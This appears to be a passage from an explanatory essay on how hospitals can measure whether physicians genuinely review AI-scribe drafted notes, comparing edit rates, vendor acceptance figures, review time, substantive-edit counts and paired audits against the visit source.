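Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking what share of notes physicians edit heavily and what share they leave unedited, as an early sign of changes in vigilance. UCSF tracks edits by section and lists automation bias among the things it monitors. According to UCSF's *Overview of Approach*, a panel of clinicians, data scientists and others chose the hospital's measures for AI scribes by rating each candidate from 1 to 9. A measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. UCSF shares the final list only on request.

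Edit rates are practical to measure. A computer can calculate them for every note on the day the doctor signs it, while an audit covers a small sample weeks later.

Edit rates are also good at detecting a doctor who has stopped reading, because that doctor stops restyling too. The second doctor's edit rate in the example would fall from 10% to zero, and the change would show up quickly. If a doctor normally leaves 15% of notes unedited and each note is independent of the last, the chance that any given five in a row will be unedited is about 1 in 13,000. Real notes aren't fully independent, since a morning of simple follow-up visits may produce several good drafts, but 20 unedited notes in a row would still be reason to call the doctor.

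Comparing doctors can help identify the cause of a drop in edit rate. If everyone's rate drops on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause. If one doctor's rate falls gradually over three months while their colleagues' rates stay level, a change in that doctor's habits or personal settings is more likely.

### The case against

Doctors can keep editing drafts after they stop checking the facts. If the second doctor in the example kept restyling but corrected no errors, the edit rate would fall only from 10% to 6%, and in drafts with as few errors as those at Davis it would barely change. This is probably the more common way for review to decline, because a plausible but wrong dose doesn't annoy a reader the way a long-winded paragraph does. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns against confusing a clinician's formal responsibility for a note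 with effective oversight, partly because omissions and shifts of emphasis are hard to see in the text.

Taylor and colleagues call the percentage edited a secondary indicator of note quality, but they also want to use editing trends to detect declining vigilance. A fall could therefore mean that the notes have improved or that reviewers are checking them less carefully. Both readings are reasonable, so anyone acting on the figure needs other evidence as well.

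Vendors naturally prefer the good news. Kang and Zhang report that clinicians accepted 97.99% of the text in Knowtex's drafts, across more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties. They call this figure "Effort Reduction" and define it as

words of the draft kept in the signed note ÷ words in the draft

The headline figure doesn't count formatting changes against the software. Counting them would lower it to 95.7% at worst. Like the acceptance rate from the six-hospital network, it also excludes text that the clinician adds, so it doesn't count the edits that fix omissions, the most common problem at Davis.

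Clinicians kept 97.99% of the words in the drafts, which is not reassuring as a measure of oversight. They deleted or rewrote about six words of a typical 300-word draft, enough to correct two three-word errors if they changed nothing else. Either the drafts contained very few false statements, or clinicians left some in.

Kang and Zhang acknowledge that accepted text isn't necessarily correct, and that readers can't tell from the published figures whether clinicians kept clinical content or template text they never meant to edit. The software also reuses material from the previous visit's signed note, so an error that a doctor misses in March could return in June's draft. If the doctor missed it again, it would count as accepted a second time. The company audits a sample of signed notes for factual errors but doesn't publish the results.

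A physician may read a note and leave it unedited because it needs no changes. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, cites the Davis physicians' unedited notes, nearly 15% of the total, as a sign of slipping attention and advises practices to watch for doctors who stop editing. But physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated at Davis. If those ratings were roughly right, doctors could have properly left far more notes unedited. Personal habit matters too. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a translated segment stayed unedited depended strongly on the translator.

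An edit rate will become less informative if anyone's job depends on it. Jodyn Platt, who spoke at the same National Academies workshop as Lee, showed a slide with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a hospital flags unedited notes, a doctor can avoid the flag by deleting a comma from each one. Axon's minimum-change setting for police reports invites the same behavior on a larger scale. A vendor that advertises low edit rates has the opposite incentive, to make drafts that doctors will leave alone.

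Monitoring is also useful only if someone acts on the results. According to Lee, hospitals promise to monitor AI after they introduce it, but end up with dashboards they don't have the staff to act on.

### Adding review time

Kang and Zhang propose measuring how much time clinicians actively spend on each draft. If a clinician keeps nearly all the text and spends almost no time reviewing it, they consider that a direct sign of rubber-stamping.

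This is an improvement because it can distinguish some unread notes from notes that a doctor read and approved. A 300-word note takes about a minute to read, so a physician who signs one in five seconds, as in Lee's description of a busy clinic, can't have read it all. By contrast, clinicians in one simulation cited by *For the record* spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

Longer review times are harder to interpret because the doctor may have been checking a dose or answering the phone. Sarti and colleagues found that, among translators who did read the text, speed had no clear relationship to how much their editing improved it. A hospital can therefore use review time to find notes that nobody read, but shouldn't use it to rank reviewers who did read their notes.

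### Uses that survive the objections

Edit logs are most useful when somebody already knows that a draft is wrong. If a doctor normally corrects half of the errors in drafts, the chance of that doctor leaving 10 drafts unedited, when each contains one error, is 1 in 1,024. A doctor who leaves all 10 unedited therefore very probably corrects fewer than half of errors, and the hospital can conclude this without assuming anything about writing style.

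Finding 10 faulty drafts is difficult. Physicians at Davis reported a serious problem in about one draft in 19, so a doctor would have to review roughly 190 drafts to encounter 10. Hospitals could find some faulty drafts with little work, for example by having a computer compare the doses in drafts with the prescriptions the doctor entered that day. When a vendor discovers that an update has been mixing up speakers, the hospital can look up which doctors signed the affected drafts unchanged.

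An edit to a faulty draft doesn't show that the physician corrected the error. In the patient-message experiment, some physicians edited faulty drafts but left the errors in.

Edit logs can also help a hospital decide which notes to recheck, as eBay's researchers did with runs of barely edited translations. They are still a fair measure of roughly how much rewriting the software leaves to the doctor, which is what vendors originally wanted to know.

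### Counting only substantive edits

Leaving style changes out of the count would remove much of the "other words" from the model. The count would then be three words for one of the two doctors in the first example and 12 for the other.

That comparison works because both doctors had the same draft. In practice, doctors review different drafts, so the number of corrections depends on both how many errors the drafts contained and what share the doctor corrected. If a doctor makes 40 corrections in 100 notes, the drafts may have contained 40 errors, all of which the doctor fixed, or 160, of which 120 remain. A fall in substantive edits could therefore come from better drafts or weaker checking.

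Substantive edits also include ungrounded ones, which are common in visit notes. A doctor who adds the evening's test results to every note will have a high count of substantive edits, even without correcting any of the software's errors. Some substantive edits are also wrong. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, judged whether each edit made by 33 translation students was correct and whether it was necessary. In an earlier pilot with five of these students, 38% of edits were unnecessary and 9% were incorrect.

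Sorting edits by computer adds another source of error. Jeong and colleagues' language model agreed with clinicians 75% of the time about which edits were clinical. Suppose a program is right equally often about which edits correct an error, and 10 of a doctor's 100 edits are corrections. The program will label 30 edits as corrections, but only seven or eight of them will be. If the doctor then stops correcting errors but makes the other 90 edits as before, the program will still report 22 or 23 corrections. The hospital would see corrections fall by a quarter when they had stopped entirely.

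Even so, counting grounded corrections is useful because it gives vendors a list of mistakes to fix, and doctors can't raise the count by moving paragraphs around.

### Auditing drafts and signed notes against the source

A paired audit measures the correction rate directly. It requires the source, the draft and the signed document for the same visits, and it could work like this:

1. The hospital draws a random sample of visits before the recordings or transcripts expire.
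2. An auditor lists the errors in each draft by comparing it with the source, without seeing the signed note, so that the doctor's edits don't influence the list.
3. A second auditor looks up each listed error in the signed note and records whether the doctor corrected it, changed it to something else that was wrong, or left it.
4. The second auditor also searches the signed note for errors that weren't in the draft.
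5. The doctor explains any new facts that the source doesn't support, such as an examination finding that nobody spoke aloud.

Comparing the number of errors before and after editing understates both how many errors reviewers fix and how many they introduce. Minder and colleagues' experts started with 353 errors and finished with 131, a net reduction of 63%, but they had corrected 72% of the original errors and introduced 33 new ones. Tracking individual errors takes more work than comparing totals. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a study of translation data, compares totals because a computer can't easily determine whether an editor fixed a particular error.

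Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for auditors. When people marked the errors in the 24 abstracts, the average score rose from 62 out of 100 for the experts' drafts to 87 for the corrected versions. Minder and colleagues also used COMET, a trained program that rates a translation by comparing it with the source text. The COMET scores showed almost no improvement, with the average rising from 77.8 to 78.6.

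The main drawback of audits is the expert time they take. Jeong and colleagues' experts needed 22.5 hours to make 75 judgments about individual edits to hospital summaries, or 18 minutes each. Visit notes should be quicker to check because the source is one conversation instead of a whole hospital stay, but auditors would have to check the entire note, not just individual edits.

Audits would also need many notes. At Davis's rate of 0.4 problems per draft, 100 notes would contain about 40 problems. If doctors had corrected half of them, the margin of error on the correction rate would be about 15 percentage points either way. Finding 40 drafts with a serious problem would take around 750 notes. A hospital can review that many for a department or a software product but hardly for each doctor, so audits can't fully replace signals that take less work to collect.

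Edit logs can make the audit more efficient. A hospital that suspects its unedited notes could audit 50 of those and 50 edited ones, then weight the results by how common each group is. Suppose the auditors find 0.3 retained errors per unedited note and 0.1 per edited note, and 15% of all notes are unedited. The hospital's overall figure is

0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.13 retained errors per note

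The unweighted average would be 0.2, which is 50% too high. In this example, the edited notes contain about two-thirds of all the retained errors because they far outnumber the unedited notes. An audit of only the unedited notes would therefore miss most of the retained errors.
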